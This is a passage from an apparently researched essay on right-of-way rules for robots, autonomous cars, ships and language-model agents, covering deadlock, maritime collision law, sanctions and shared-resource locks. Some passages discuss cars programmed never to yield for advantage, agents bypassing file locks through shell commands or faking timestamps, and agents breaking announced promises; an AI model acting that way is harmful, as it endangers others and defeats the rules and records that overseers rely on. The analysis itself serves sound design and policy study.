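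But ORCA has no rule for who goes first, which is a problem in tight spaces. Suppose two robots approach a narrow doorway side by side, at the same speed and the same distance from it. If each makes the same adjustment to avoid the other, they stay level and neither can go through. They face the same problem as the identical cars in section 1. Chandra and colleagues conclude that methods like ORCA generally work well for pairs, but that robots using them can stall in symmetrical doorways and head-on corridors unless something breaks the symmetry.

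A social mini-game is a situation in which at least two agents would occupy the same space for some time if they followed any of the paths they prefer, so at least one has to change its plan. When two people reach a doorway together, one usually slows down just enough for the other to go first. A robot that yields by stopping or moving aside also resolves the conflict, but it loses more time.

A right-hand rule for robots, with priority passing clockwise, can break the symmetry. According to the survey, this can resolve deadlocks, but it can also be unfair and make a fast robot with low priority brake suddenly.

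Another approach, ORCA-MAPF, uses ORCA until a robot's average speed falls below a threshold, which suggests a deadlock. The robots nearby then share their positions and other local information, draw the same grid of the area, and each solve the same route-planning problem. They reach the same answer without a coordinator because they all use the same information and method. After following the planned routes, they return to ORCA. The survey cites an increase from 15% to 99% in some tests, but calls the figure both a success rate and a safety rate. Robots from different makers would need a shared standard for the fallback, because different route planners could produce sensible plans that conflict.

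### What grows with the number of agents

The number of agents that affect each other at once often matters more than the total number. A warehouse may have a thousand robots but only three at any one doorway. Chandra and colleagues say that most social mini-games involve two to four agents, and recommend measuring how a method's computing time grows with the size of these groups. Route planners that divide space and time into steps can handle more than a thousand robots, while methods that use mathematical analysis to rule out deadlock usually cover only a few.

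Small groups can also be linked by a shared robot. If robot B meets A at one doorway and C at the next, a delay at the first affects what happens at the second. A planner can treat the doorways separately and accept some extra waiting, or plan for all three robots together and do more computation.

For larger groups of vehicles with different aims, *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search for an equilibrium with a single optimisation problem. The method gives the whole group one score, called a potential function. When one vehicle changes its plan, the change in the group score roughly matches the change in that vehicle's own score, where lower is better for both. If the group's plan minimises the group score, no vehicle can gain much by departing from it alone.

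The match is poor when vehicles affect each other unequally, such as when a lorry affects a small car more than the car affects the lorry. Hu and Wang's group correct for this by giving each vehicle's costs a different weight in the score. In a simulation with nine vehicles, one could have cut its costs by 65% by departing from the original plan. After the correction, none could have cut its costs by as much as 4%.

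Hu and colleagues also simulated 30 vehicles heading for the same target, and eight at a crossing without signals. At the crossing, they gave one road priority by penalizing its vehicles 30 times as heavily for departing from their target speed. Vehicles on the other road that were already at the crossing sped up to clear it, while those behind them slowed down and waited.

This is a larger group than in the ship tests, but the method protects less well against collisions because it treats a collision only as a large penalty, which other penalties could in principle outweigh. Someone must also know every vehicle's aims in advance to calculate the plan. Each vehicle then acts on its own position and speed without observing the others, so it wouldn't respond if one of them did something unexpected. The method therefore suits a fleet with a single operator better than vehicles from different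 makers that meet by chance.

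## What should an agent do when another breaks the rule?

A right-of-way rule requires one agent to yield, but the agent with priority also needs instructions because the other will sometimes fail to yield. The other agent may be bluffing, have a faulty sensor, or believe that it has priority.

Timing a response is hard because an agent may have to act before it can be sure that the other has broken the rule. Suppose two cars are the same distance from a crossing, both travelling at 50 km/h. Each needs about 28 metres to stop, 14 to react and 14 to brake. The car that must yield can start braking as late as 14 metres from the crossing, so the car with priority can't be certain before then that the other has broken the rule. But to stop in time, the car with priority has to decide when it is still 28 metres away. If it waits until it is certain, it will be too late to avoid a crash. If it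 always brakes at 28 metres when the other car is still at full speed, it will also brake for cars that were about to yield, and both may stop.

A designer can ease this problem by giving the yielding car an earlier deadline. If that car must be visibly slowing by 42 metres, the car with priority has one second to notice that it isn't slowing before the last chance to stop.

### Hold course, may act, must act

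Rule 17 of the COLREGs, which NOAA's *U.S. Coast Pilot 8* (2026) reproduces, covers this situation for ships. The ship with priority must at first keep its course and speed. It may take avoiding action as soon as it becomes apparent that the other ship is not taking appropriate action. Once the ships are so close that the other ship can't prevent a collision alone, the ship with priority must do whatever will best help to avoid one. The other ship must yield throughout.

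Whether the ship with priority may act depends on what the other ship visibly does or fails to do, and whether it must act depends on how close the ships are and how they can still maneuver. It follows the same steps whatever the reason the other ship hasn't yielded, whether the crew is asleep, the rudder has jammed, or the captain hopes to get past first.

The duty to hold course depends partly on a ship's purpose, which others can't always see. According to the Singapore High Court (2019), "course and speed" means the course and speed that a ship was going to take for its purpose, not those it has at a particular moment. A ship can therefore slow down to pick up a pilot, or turn to follow a bend in a river, without breaking the rule. For machines, it would be safer to limit this exception to manoeuvres with an obvious reason, such as a bend, because the yielding machine could then predict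 them.

### When permission to act becomes a duty

In May 1991, the ore carrier Topaz and the smaller bulk carrier Irapua collided off Brazil on a clear night. They had been on crossing courses, each making about 14 knots. The Irapua was required to yield, but its crew never noticed the Topaz, either by eye or on radar. The officer on the Topaz first saw the Irapua half an hour before the collision, when it was 12 nautical miles away. He turned 10° to starboard when the ships were about three miles apart, then hard to starboard 90 seconds before they hit.

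The English judge Gross (2003), in *Owners of the Ship "Topaz" v Owners of the Ship "Irapua"*, held the Topaz 20% to blame. Two experienced mariners advised him that good seamanship had required a turn of at least 30° by the time the ships were three miles apart, eight to ten minutes before the collision. The wording of Rule 17 only permits action at that stage, but Gross held that the officer had a duty to act. He called the 10° turn a "nibble". He also found that the final stage, when the rule itself requires action, began when the ships were about two miles apart, five minutes before the collision. The officer's last turn came more than three minutes into that stage.

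Gross relied on the Court of Appeal's 1996 decision about the Koscierzyna, which the Hanjin Singapore had struck in the stern while overtaking in the Bay of Biscay. Zhao's *Shall the Vessel Being Overtaken Give Way to the Overtaking?* reviews that case and The Lok Vivek, and finds that both concluded that good seamanship can require a ship to act before the compulsory stage, even though Rule 17 says "may".

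This leaves little time in which acting is optional. Gross thought the permission to act applied when the Topaz and the Irapua were three to four miles apart, and the duty to act applied at about three miles. The ships were getting a mile closer every two and a half minutes.

The owners of the Topaz argued that its officer could wait because the Irapua was smaller and more manoeuvrable, and so could have avoided the collision later. The mariners replied that the officer had no way of knowing the Irapua's size or how well it could manoeuvre. Their approach suits agents that can't inspect each other, because the point at which an agent must act doesn't depend on hidden facts about the other.

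It is less helpful to a programmer who needs to know that point in advance. The judge settled the distances almost 12 years after the collision, with expert advice, and only for that encounter. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2020) notes that good seamanship is not a fixed standard, whereas makers of autonomous ships have to program the ships' decisions beforehand. A regulator could publish a threshold, preferably as a time to collision, because three miles is short between fast ships at sea but very long in a harbour. Any number would sometimes be wrong, but both ships would at least have the same one to work from.

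### When both ships take action

If the ship with priority acts too early, it may cancel out the other's attempt to yield. Suppose ship A is heading north and ship B west, at the same speed and each a mile from the point where their courses cross. A has B on its starboard side, so it turns 45° to starboard to pass behind B. If B's crew loses patience at the same moment and turns 45° to port, the ships will be heading straight at each other. If B turns 45° to starboard instead, they never come closer than a mile.

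Under Rule 17, a powered ship (B) that acts early in a crossing encounter should therefore not turn to port for a ship (A) on its port side, if circumstances allow. This works because it limits B to turns compatible with A's most likely manoeuvre. It doesn't help if both crews slow down. If both ships halve their speed, the bearing stays the same and they still collide, only later.

Something similar happened near Singapore before the collision that led to the High Court's 2019 ruling. Less than four minutes before impact, the Mount Apo and the Hanjin Ras Laffan were about 1.2 miles apart. The Mount Apo's crew had stopped its engine to let the other ship pass ahead, but the other ship was slowing too. Experts for both sides agreed that the ships still had time and space to avoid each other. Both crews kept slowing and making small course changes, then spent nearly a minute on the radio discussing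 which side to pass on. During that call the Hanjin Ras Laffan turned to port, which swung its stern towards the Mount Apo, and the Mount Apo's captain ordered a hard turn to port.

The case shows that two crews can collide even when both are trying to give way. It is less clear evidence about early action, because the owners disputed whether the crossing rule applied, and the court also faulted the Mount Apo for crossing a traffic lane at a shallow angle.

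Some commentators quoted by Zhao recognise another stage. If the ship with priority hasn't used its permission to act, it must hold its course again for a short time, because the ships are now so close that a last manoeuvre by the yielding ship could counteract its own. This stage is hard to reconcile with a duty to act early, and if two makers read the rules differently, their ships would misjudge each other.

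The choice is easier for cars in separate lanes because braking doesn't move one car into the other's path. Braking early mainly delays the car, unless another car is close behind.

### First and second responses

*A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) classifies road users' actions by their first response to the rule and then by their response to each other. The table shows the first response to the rule.

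| | Starts to go | Waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with priority | Adherence | Relinquishment |
| Agent that must yield | Violation | Adherence |

Each strategy is then either responsive or unresponsive. A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing and keeps a steady pace while a car turns towards them shows unresponsive adherence. If the pedestrian slows down or hurries because of the car, the adherence is responsive. Sarkar and colleagues add labels for agents that start aggressively and for those that avoid the conflict by taking another path, such as a pedestrian who walks behind a car blocking the way.

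When both agents start to go, each must respond again, which creates a second crossing game. A right-of-way rule that covers only the first response does not solve the second game. Rule 17 partly solves it by specifying when the ship with priority should respond and which way it should not turn.

Sarkar and colleagues used the taxonomy to compare two planning models on a map of a New York intersection. They simulated 1,250 encounters between a pedestrian with priority and a turning car, and 2,500 between two turning cars. The agents chose new movements every 1.3 seconds over a four-second horizon. In the first model, each agent assumed the other did not reason strategically. The second model searched for an approximate equilibrium.

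The pedestrian walked and the car waited, as the law requires, in about 30% of the first model's pedestrian games and in fewer than 10% of the second's. With both models, the pedestrian and the car often waited for each other. In the games between two cars, the car that should have yielded often went first while the other waited. Agents with priority usually stuck to their first response, whether that was going or waiting.

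These percentages don't describe real traffic. The researchers used video clips from New York to illustrate the categories, not to count how often each occurs. The simulated agents also knew each other's tolerance for risk, which real agents can't observe. The software assigns labels from the sequence of moves alone, so it labels a pedestrian who keeps walking "unresponsive" even if the car waited and there was nothing to respond to. The same pedestrian might have jumped back from a car that kept coming. A single encounter in which everyone obeys the rule therefore reveals little about how an agent would respond to a rule-breaker.

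Recordings of ordinary traffic have a similar limit. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted a game-theoretic model to 819 human-driven vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C. The model had no explicit priority rules, yet it reproduced the vehicles' paths to within a metre on average. But the researchers could not determine from the recordings how much weight drivers gave to avoiding a conflict. Before they adjusted the model, 43% of simulated conflicts tighter than any in the recordings ended in a collision.

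### How people respond to cars that don't yield

Experiments can create violations that are rare in recordings. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 50 people who drove in virtual reality through a four-way crossing with yield signs. An automated car matched each driver's speed so that both arrived at about the same time. It followed one of three policies: never yield, always yield before proceeding, or imitate human drivers. The table, calculated from the researchers' counts, shows how often the person went first.

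| Automated car's policy | Person had priority | Automated car had priority |
|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 4 of 74 (5%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Imitates human drivers | 52 of 75 (69%) | 34 of 75 (45%) |
| Always yields first | 61 of 75 (81%) | 54 of 75 (72%) |

Legal priority made a difference of 24 percentage points when the automated car drove like a person, but almost none when it never yielded. The people in the simulator did roughly what a ship should do under Rule 17 and gave way to a car that was visibly not going to stop. That was sensible, but it let the car go first by breaking the rule. When the car always yielded, people often went first even when the car had priority.

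The participants lived in New York City, were 27 years old on average and faced no real danger, so the percentages may not hold on a street. The car's speed was also matched to theirs, so neither side had the early lead that settles many real encounters.

Broaddus and colleagues cite 2023 research by Brown and others that documented driverless cars failing to yield when they should, and failing to proceed when someone had yielded to them. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) reports that pedestrians slowed down near automated cars even when the cars moved smoothly, probably because they saw no clear sign that the cars would yield.

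Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, made both errors in tests. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that it had priority in a roundabout and didn't react to an aggressive car until the car had entered its path, which led to a crash. It also stopped and blocked an intersection because it predicted that another car would run a red light. In the first case it relied too heavily on the rule, and in the second it ignored good evidence that the other car would obey.

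*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports later simulations in which the same software never hit a pedestrian on a marked crossing, but collided in 79% of tests in which someone crossed elsewhere. The software may have relied on the marking to anticipate people, although the two sets of tests may also have differed in difficulty. After a pedestrian had crossed at the marked crossing, it usually waited several seconds longer than necessary. The researchers chose many dangerous cases, and they estimate that the software crashes about 1,000 times as often per mile as a human driver, so the results are weak evidence about commercial robotaxis.

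Software can also learn to coordinate without using the cue that legally determines who must yield. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tested a driving policy that had no explicit reward for yielding at stop lines. In 63 simulated encounters between a car on a main road and one behind a stop line, hiding the line changed which car yielded in only one. Such a policy may work well among copies of itself, but a human driver may rely on a stop line that the other car ignores.

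### Should fault depend on intention?

Collision law at sea mostly judges conduct. The Irapua's owners bore 80% of the blame, even though its crew never knew that the Topaz was there and so didn't choose to break the rule. Gross also thought it made no difference whether the Topaz's officer acted too late through misjudgment or inexperience.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin defend a similar approach to AI in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many laws depend on what a person intended. Ayres and Balkin argue that AI systems have no intentions, so the law should hold them to objective standards of behaviour and hold the people and companies behind them responsible.

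An objective standard for right-of-way doesn't need to assume that programs lack intentions. One can dispute that assumption, because a program that brakes as a bluff behaves much like a person who intends to deceive. But even if the program does have intentions, the other car can't see them in time to respond, and a court may not be able to establish them afterwards.

A better objection is that intention affects how likely a breach is to happen again, and therefore how severe the response should be. The Singapore High Court cites the principle that a deliberate act may be more culpable than an omission. A crew that saw another ship and pushed ahead anyway is a different problem from a crew with a broken radar. For machines, a court could often look for intention in the company instead. If a manufacturer decides that its cars will never yield, there may be emails and design documents to prove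 it.

An objective standard also has to be based on what a competent agent would have done, not just on the letter of the rules. Rule 2 of the COLREGs holds crews responsible for neglecting any precaution that special circumstances require, and the Topaz was at fault partly because it held its course for too long. Norton Rose Fulbright expects competence to be judged by the human standard while crewed and autonomous ships share the sea. An autonomous ship that can see in the dark might then escape blame for ignoring something a human lookout would have missed.

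### What a sanction needs

Liability for collisions doesn't fully protect priority. As the Singapore High Court explains, a breach counts as fault only if it helped to cause the collision and damage. In Broaddus and colleagues' simulator, the car that never yielded took the other driver's turn in 70 of 74 trials. On a real road, if the other driver brakes in time, there is no damage to claim for and the car's manufacturer keeps the advantage. The penalty has to apply to the breach itself to deter this. If taking a turn is worth 1 and the authorities detect one breach in ten, the penalty must be above 10.

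The breach has to be observable, and the people involved are poor witnesses. The Topaz's officer said that he first turned when the ships were six miles apart, but the judge found that they were about three miles apart. In the Singapore case, the judge preferred the recorded data to either captain's testimony. Machines keep more exact records, but a log shows only what the machine perceived. If two cars each wrongly conclude that they arrived first, each car's log will show that the other broke the rule. Investigators need an independent record, such as footage from a roadside camera, to settle the matter. They can then judge the breach from the agents' paths alone, as in the check for rule-breakers that Lercher and colleagues tested on ships.

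Investigators must also be able to identify the agent. A number plate identifies one car, but the software that broke the rule may also run in thousands of others. It therefore makes sense to pool the records of all cars that run the same version. This would also catch a fleet whose cars each break the rule too rarely to attract attention.

Pooled records help with the last difficulty, telling a deliberate breach from a sensor error. Suppose an honest car misreads its role and fails to yield in 5% of the encounters where it should, while a car programmed to exploit the rule fails in 15%. If one car in 20 is exploitative, a car that fails to yield once has only a 14% chance of being one of them. If the authorities instead investigate any version with ten or more failures over 100 such encounters, they will catch an exploitative version about 94% of the time and wrongly suspect an honest one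 about 3% of the time.

This assumes that errors are independent. A faulty map could make a car break the rule by mistake at the same junction every day, so investigators would need to check whether the failures cluster in one place. They would also need to check whether most of the failures benefit the car, since a sensor error should make it wait needlessly as well as go when it shouldn't.

Compensation doesn't require distinguishing honest errors from deliberate violations. If a manufacturer has to pay for the harm its cars cause when they fail to yield, it has a reason to fix a bad sensor as well as a policy of deliberately not yielding. The distinction matters for penalties on top of compensation, because a large fine for every honest error would push manufacturers towards cars that wait even when they have priority.

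## Do such rules work for software agents built on language models?

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a loop in which a language model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model reads the result before planning the next one. Organisations already use such agents to write code and answer customers, so two agents may need the same file, account or service at once. These agents have no course, speed or stopping distance, so most of the triggers used at sea and on roads have no direct equivalent.

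### What replaces approach behaviour

An agent's visible behaviour consists of the resources it requests, the locks it holds and the claims it makes. A shared system can timestamp each request. A lock records that one agent is using a resource and the others must wait. A claim might be "this is urgent" or "I am about to edit this file".

As noted in section 4, a program can send requests or copy itself with little effort, so it lacks the physical limits that make a ship's course hard to fake. A timestamp is hard to fake only if the receiving system adds it, because an agent that writes its own can enter a false time.

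Designers can put a right-of-way rule in an agent's instructions, in the software around its model, or in the resource that agents share. A rule in the instructions works only if the model follows it. Software has an advantage over roads because the shared resource can refuse a request, as when a file server rejects a change. It can therefore enforce a rule on every agent that uses it, whoever made the agent and whatever it intends.

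How much this helps depends on the kind of collision. If two agents overwrite each other's text, someone can usually restore it. If two purchasing agents both see £100 in a shared account and each spends £80, the account is overdrawn, and the sellers may not take the goods back. Computing capacity may have room for several agents but not all of them.

### Two coding agents and one file

Suppose coding agents A and B both need to edit the same file. A server gives a lock to whichever asks first, and the other waits. The lock expires after 60 seconds so that an agent that crashes while holding it doesn't block the file forever.

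The rule fails if A is slow, even when both agents obtain the lock properly. A takes the lock at 0 seconds and reads version 7 of the file. Its model is still working when the lock expires. B takes the lock at 61 seconds and also reads version 7. A has not detected that its lock expired, so it saves its changes at 75 seconds. At 90 seconds B saves its own edit of version 7, which overwrites A's changes.

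The server can prevent this by checking that an agent still holds the lock when it saves. It then rejects A's changes at 75 seconds, and A has to read the new version and start again. The server can also check that the file hasn't changed since the agent read it. This check prevents the loss too, but used alone it would accept A's late changes and reject B's, so B would have to redo its work despite holding the valid lock.

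The length of the lock also matters. If editing times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 30 seconds, about 14% of edits outlast a 60-second lock, but only 0.25% outlast a three-minute one. With the longer lock, though, other agents wait longer if the agent holding it crashes. If every edit takes 75 seconds, no agent can finish under a 60-second lock, because each one loses the lock and starts again. Once the server checks every save, a badly chosen length wastes time but can't cause a lost edit.

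The designer could let agents renew their locks. But if the surrounding software renews locks automatically, an agent whose model is stuck in a loop can keep the file indefinitely. A limit on renewals restores liveness, though it will sometimes interrupt a long, productive edit.

Two other failures are harder to fix at the server. Many coding agents can run commands on the computer, and an agent that changes the file that way bypasses the lock. Locks on individual files can also miss conflicts between files. If A renames a function in one file while B locks another file and adds code that uses the old name, the program breaks even though both agents obeyed the rule. Locking the whole project would prevent this, but every other agent would have to wait.

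When clashes are rare, a designer might drop the lock and keep only the version check. If 5% of 75-second edits clash and one agent has to redo its work each time, this adds an average of less than four seconds per edit. That delay is reasonable for text, but the method doesn't work for payments or emails, which an agent can't take back.

### Five philosophers and five forks

Agents often need two resources at once, which can lead to deadlock. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described the standard example in 1965. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat. The three programs in section 6 form the same kind of circle, with each holding a file another one needs.

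*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gave this problem to language models. In each test, copies of one model played all the philosophers and were told to avoid deadlock, eat as many meals as possible in total, and share fairly. At each step, a philosopher could take the left fork, take the right fork, release its forks or wait. If two reached for the same fork, the lower-numbered philosopher got it. A philosopher with both forks ate and then put them down. A run counted as a deadlock if every fork was taken and nobody held two, or if 30 steps passed before everyone had eaten enough meals.

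In one version, all five philosophers chose at the same time. In the other, they took turns and could see what the previous one had done. The table gives the share of runs that ended in deadlock. Each share is based on 20 or 30 runs.

| Agent | All choose at once | One after another |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
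| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random choices | 13% | 0% |

When all the philosophers chose at once, no model deadlocked less often than random choice, although GPT-5.2's rate was close enough that the difference could be chance. Philosophers that choose at random are less likely to all make the same move. Acting in turn gives the philosophers a difference they can all see, which was enough for most models. Claude's copies failed because they waited too often, on about 36% of their moves in the deadlocked runs, and none put down its fork.

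Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions for Gemini, the model that deadlocked most. All the philosophers still chose at once.

| Change for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Deadlock | Meals per step, whole group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Told to predict what its neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
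| Told to delay sometimes | 0% | 0.28 |
| Told which fork to take first, by its number | 0% | 0.73 |

The last change is closest to a right-of-way rule. Even-numbered philosophers took the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left, so each needed to know only its own number. This rule produced the most meals, with the same total in all 20 runs, but divided them less evenly than any other condition in the study.

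Asking the model to predict its neighbours' moves prevented deadlock nearly as well. But those instructions also advised it to consider waiting if everyone was likely to grab a fork, so they contained part of a rule. Showing the model the last three or five steps made no detectable difference. With ten philosophers instead of five, Gemini's deadlock rate fell to 10%, probably because ten philosophers are less likely than five to all end up holding one fork each.

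The messages test how reliable declared claims are. With three rounds, the philosophers did what they had announced only 76% of the time, although they shared a goal and had no reason to mislead each other. An agent with priority in the crossing game needs to be more than five-sixths sure that the other will wait before it goes, so a promise to wait wouldn't be enough on its own if such promises were no more reliable than that.

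Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents coordinate. The protocol has a large effect, since one extra paragraph of instructions cut Gemini's deadlock rate from 90% to 0%. But the model matters too, because deadlock rates ranged from 25% to 90% across models under identical conditions. Zero deadlocks in 20 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. All the models date from 2025, and the researchers never tested different models together or gave an agent a reason to cheat.

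### Competing for limited capacity

When a resource has room for several agents, a right-of-way rule must determine which of them may use it now. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied what happens without such a rule. Seven agents repeatedly chose whether to try to use a resource with room for one to six of them. They saw how many had tried in recent rounds, but didn't know the capacity or how many agents there were. If too many tried, the resource was overloaded and the agents that had stayed away scored a point. Otherwise, the agents that had tried scored a point.

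The agents used very small language models, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model predicted the next round's demand, and other software turned that prediction into the agent's probability of trying. Some agents tended to follow the prediction, and others tended to do the opposite.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication. At level 1, each agent tries with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. At level 2, the agents are identical models that adjust their behaviour according to results. Levels 3 and 4 both use different models, but only those at level 4 adjust. At level 5, agents also sense each other and form groups with similar tendencies.

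When the resource had room for fewer than about half of the agents, level 1 had the least overload and level 2 had the most. When it had room for more than about 60%, levels 4 and 5 had almost no overload. Group sizes at level 5 help explain this pattern. Seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one loner. A group of three overloads a resource with room for two, but either group fits if there is room for four. In a test with 15 agents, forming groups reduced overload by 12 percentage points when there was room for six and increased it by 9 points when there was room for ten.

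Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give all the cars the same cheap software. But the results for that software, called level 1, come from a calculation about a well-tuned lottery, not a test of a simple language model. The lottery also doesn't work very well, since it overloads the stations in 32% of rounds. If the cars had public numbers and took turns in pairs, they would never overload the stations or leave one unused. They would need to know how many stations there were, or a server with that information could assign the spots.

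Johnson also reports that some agents did well while the system failed. When the resource had room for only one agent, it was overloaded about 92% of the time at level 5, yet agents that followed their predictions won 84% of rounds. But staying away from an overloaded resource counted as a win, so an agent that never tried to use the resource would have won about as often as it was overloaded.

Small models suit the cheap devices Johnson has in mind, but their results are weak evidence about large models. He cites a companion study in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse at the same game.

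### When breaking the rule costs little

When agents that clash only have to retry, they may need another reason to keep to a rule (see section 1). *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of providing one. Six language models played each other in games where each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets nothing.

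Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the average results across four such games. To make the games comparable, the researchers scaled the payoffs so that the score is 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, a score of 0.8 means an average payoff of 1.8.

| Mechanism | What it adds | Score |
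|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.072 |
| Long record | The partner's recent games, its former partners' games, and so on | 0.227 |
| Short record | The partner's own recent games | 0.321 |
| Repetition | Further rounds with the same partner | 0.587 |
| Mediation | A third party that can choose for the agents, following a public plan | 0.695 |
| Contracts | Agreed payments that depend on what each agent does | 0.801 |

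In theory, all these mechanisms can support cooperation among selfish agents. Tewolde suggests that they differ in "strategic legibility", or how easily an agent can see what has changed and what to do about it. Suppose a contract makes a lone defector pay its partner 2. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. The agent can see from these payoffs that cooperating is better whatever the other agent does.

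A record takes more interpretation, because a partner that defected last week may have been cheating or punishing a cheat. The longer record contains enough information to tell which, but the models did worse with it. Tewolde suggests that the extra detail became clutter, and notes that the agents had no agreed norm for judging it. The agents also expressed uncertainty about others' intentions far more often when they had to use records. The result resembles Schelling's tax puzzle, where extra facts led most people back to an equal split.

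These results apply to particular versions of each mechanism. The agents proposed and voted on the contracts and mediators, which may have helped, and another kind of record might work better. The games also test whether agents resist a selfish move, whereas the crossing game tests whether they agree on who goes first. The score of 0.072 is therefore weak evidence of how often two programs would clash over a file.

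Contracts could still support a right-of-way rule where clashes do little damage. Suppose both agents get 0.2 if both go, because one of them soon retries. The agent that must yield gets 0 by waiting, so it would gain by going anyway. If a contract made it pay the other agent 0.5 for going out of turn, it would end up with −0.3 and do better to wait. Some shared platform would have to detect the breach and collect the payment. Agents may also make better use of the pooled records of rule-breaking recommended in section 7 if an investigator first reduces them to a simple verdict.

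### Why well-designed agents can be incompatible

Suppose two companies each train agents to settle conflicts by comparing identity numbers. The first company's agents learn that the lower number goes first, and the second's learn that the higher number does. Each company's agents never clash when tested against copies of themselves, but agents from the two companies will clash with each other, like the cars in section 1 that yielded to opposite sides.

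Game theorists call this an equilibrium selection problem. Each agent's strategy is the best reply to a partner from its own company, but the two strategies belong to different equilibria. Further training of the same kind wouldn't help, because neither company has made a mistake that it could find in its own tests. If training is equally likely to produce either convention, two companies' agents will match half the time, and five companies' agents will all match one time in 16.

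Agents can also follow the same rule but hold different beliefs about how many others obey it. One maker may assume that 90% of agents do, and another 80%. In the crossing game, the first maker's agents will go when they have priority but the second maker's will wait, so in some encounters both agents will wait.

Researchers can use the card game Hanabi to measure conventions. Players work together to build stacks of cards in number order, but each sees only the other players' hands. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculate how often a play should fail if hints have only their literal meaning. If the hints leave eight equally likely possibilities for a card and only three could be played on the stacks, the play should fail 62.5% of the time. The convention gap is this predicted failure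 rate minus the actual one. A large gap suggests that players read more into the hints than their literal meaning.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, compared people with agents trained at five levels. Level 1 agents learned to interpret past actions literally, and agents at each higher level could infer more from them. The gap was 26 percentage points for people, 2 for level 1 agents and 22 for level 5 agents.

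Level 5 scored 24.2 points out of 25 when playing with copies of itself, while the average human pair scored 18.5. Yet it rarely used a convention that experienced players teach each other, in which a hint about one card tells the partner to play a different one. When people played a card that no hint had touched, straight after a colour hint about another card, the literal content of the hints implied a 70% failure rate, but the actual rate was 6%. No level of agent came close to showing a gap that large. Level 5 is therefore highly capable but lacks a convention that a new partner might rely on.

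Fukushima and Puphal didn't pair those agents with people, but Fukushima and colleagues analysed games between people and three other AI partners. With all three, people chose cards that had about a 40% chance of failing if the hints were taken only literally. The actual failure rate was as low as 14% with one partner, but 34% with a partner that chose its hints without reasoning about intent. One explanation is that people kept looking for hidden meaning in that partner's hints, which had less of it.

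None of these agents used language models, and Hanabi is only one game. A gap can also arise because a partner tends to point out playable cards. The human players came from a community that teaches conventions, so casual players may use fewer.

### Published standards or learned conventions?

The human players' conventions suggest that a published standard can be subtle. Their community writes down its conventions, including the quite subtle one that the agents failed to learn. Two strangers who have read the same guide can use that convention the first time they meet.

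Companies could also publish a training method instead of a rule of conduct. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested Other-Play, which discourages agents from relying on arbitrary differences that another team's agents might treat in the opposite way. The researchers trained agents for a cooperative game with 11 versions of the software. Agents from different versions averaged 4.85 when playing together, almost the same as the 4.89 for separately trained agents from the same version.

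This is encouraging for makers who agree on a method but write their own code. However, one team wrote all the versions, and it had already discarded 11 others whose agents played badly even with their usual partners. Two companies might interpret the method more differently than one team did. A method that avoids arbitrary choices must also leave identical agents some difference in their situations that they can all observe and act on.

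Published rules are easier to adopt with language-model agents, because a designer can add a rule to their instructions without retraining them. Learned conventions are more useful in situations unforeseen when a standard was written, especially when the same agents meet often. But an agent needs to know when it has met a stranger. Tewolde describes experiments in which models cooperated more when told that their partner was similar to them, even if the similarity score was arbitrary. The models also tended to overestimate their similarity to other models. An agent could therefore be wrong to assume that a stranger shares its habits, so a published rule that both have confirmed is a safer starting point.

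Whether anyone can impose a standard depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems run by one organisation, shared systems whose members agree on rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single organisation can give all its agents the same rule, and a shared platform can require agents to follow one in order to join. On the open internet, the owner of a file or service can still enforce a rule on everyone who uses it, but that rule doesn't cover conflicts that span several services. For example, two travel-booking agents might each hold a room the other's customer needs and wait for the other to release it.

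### Could agents inspect each other's code or reasoning?

Some of a software agent's internal states might be made visible to others. If an agent's decision to yield depends on a few lines of ordinary code, another agent's developer can read them and check which convention they follow. The developer also needs proof that the agent is running that code and that the agent's model can't bypass it. Reading the language model is much less useful, because its policy is spread over a huge number of numerical settings that nobody can read as rules.

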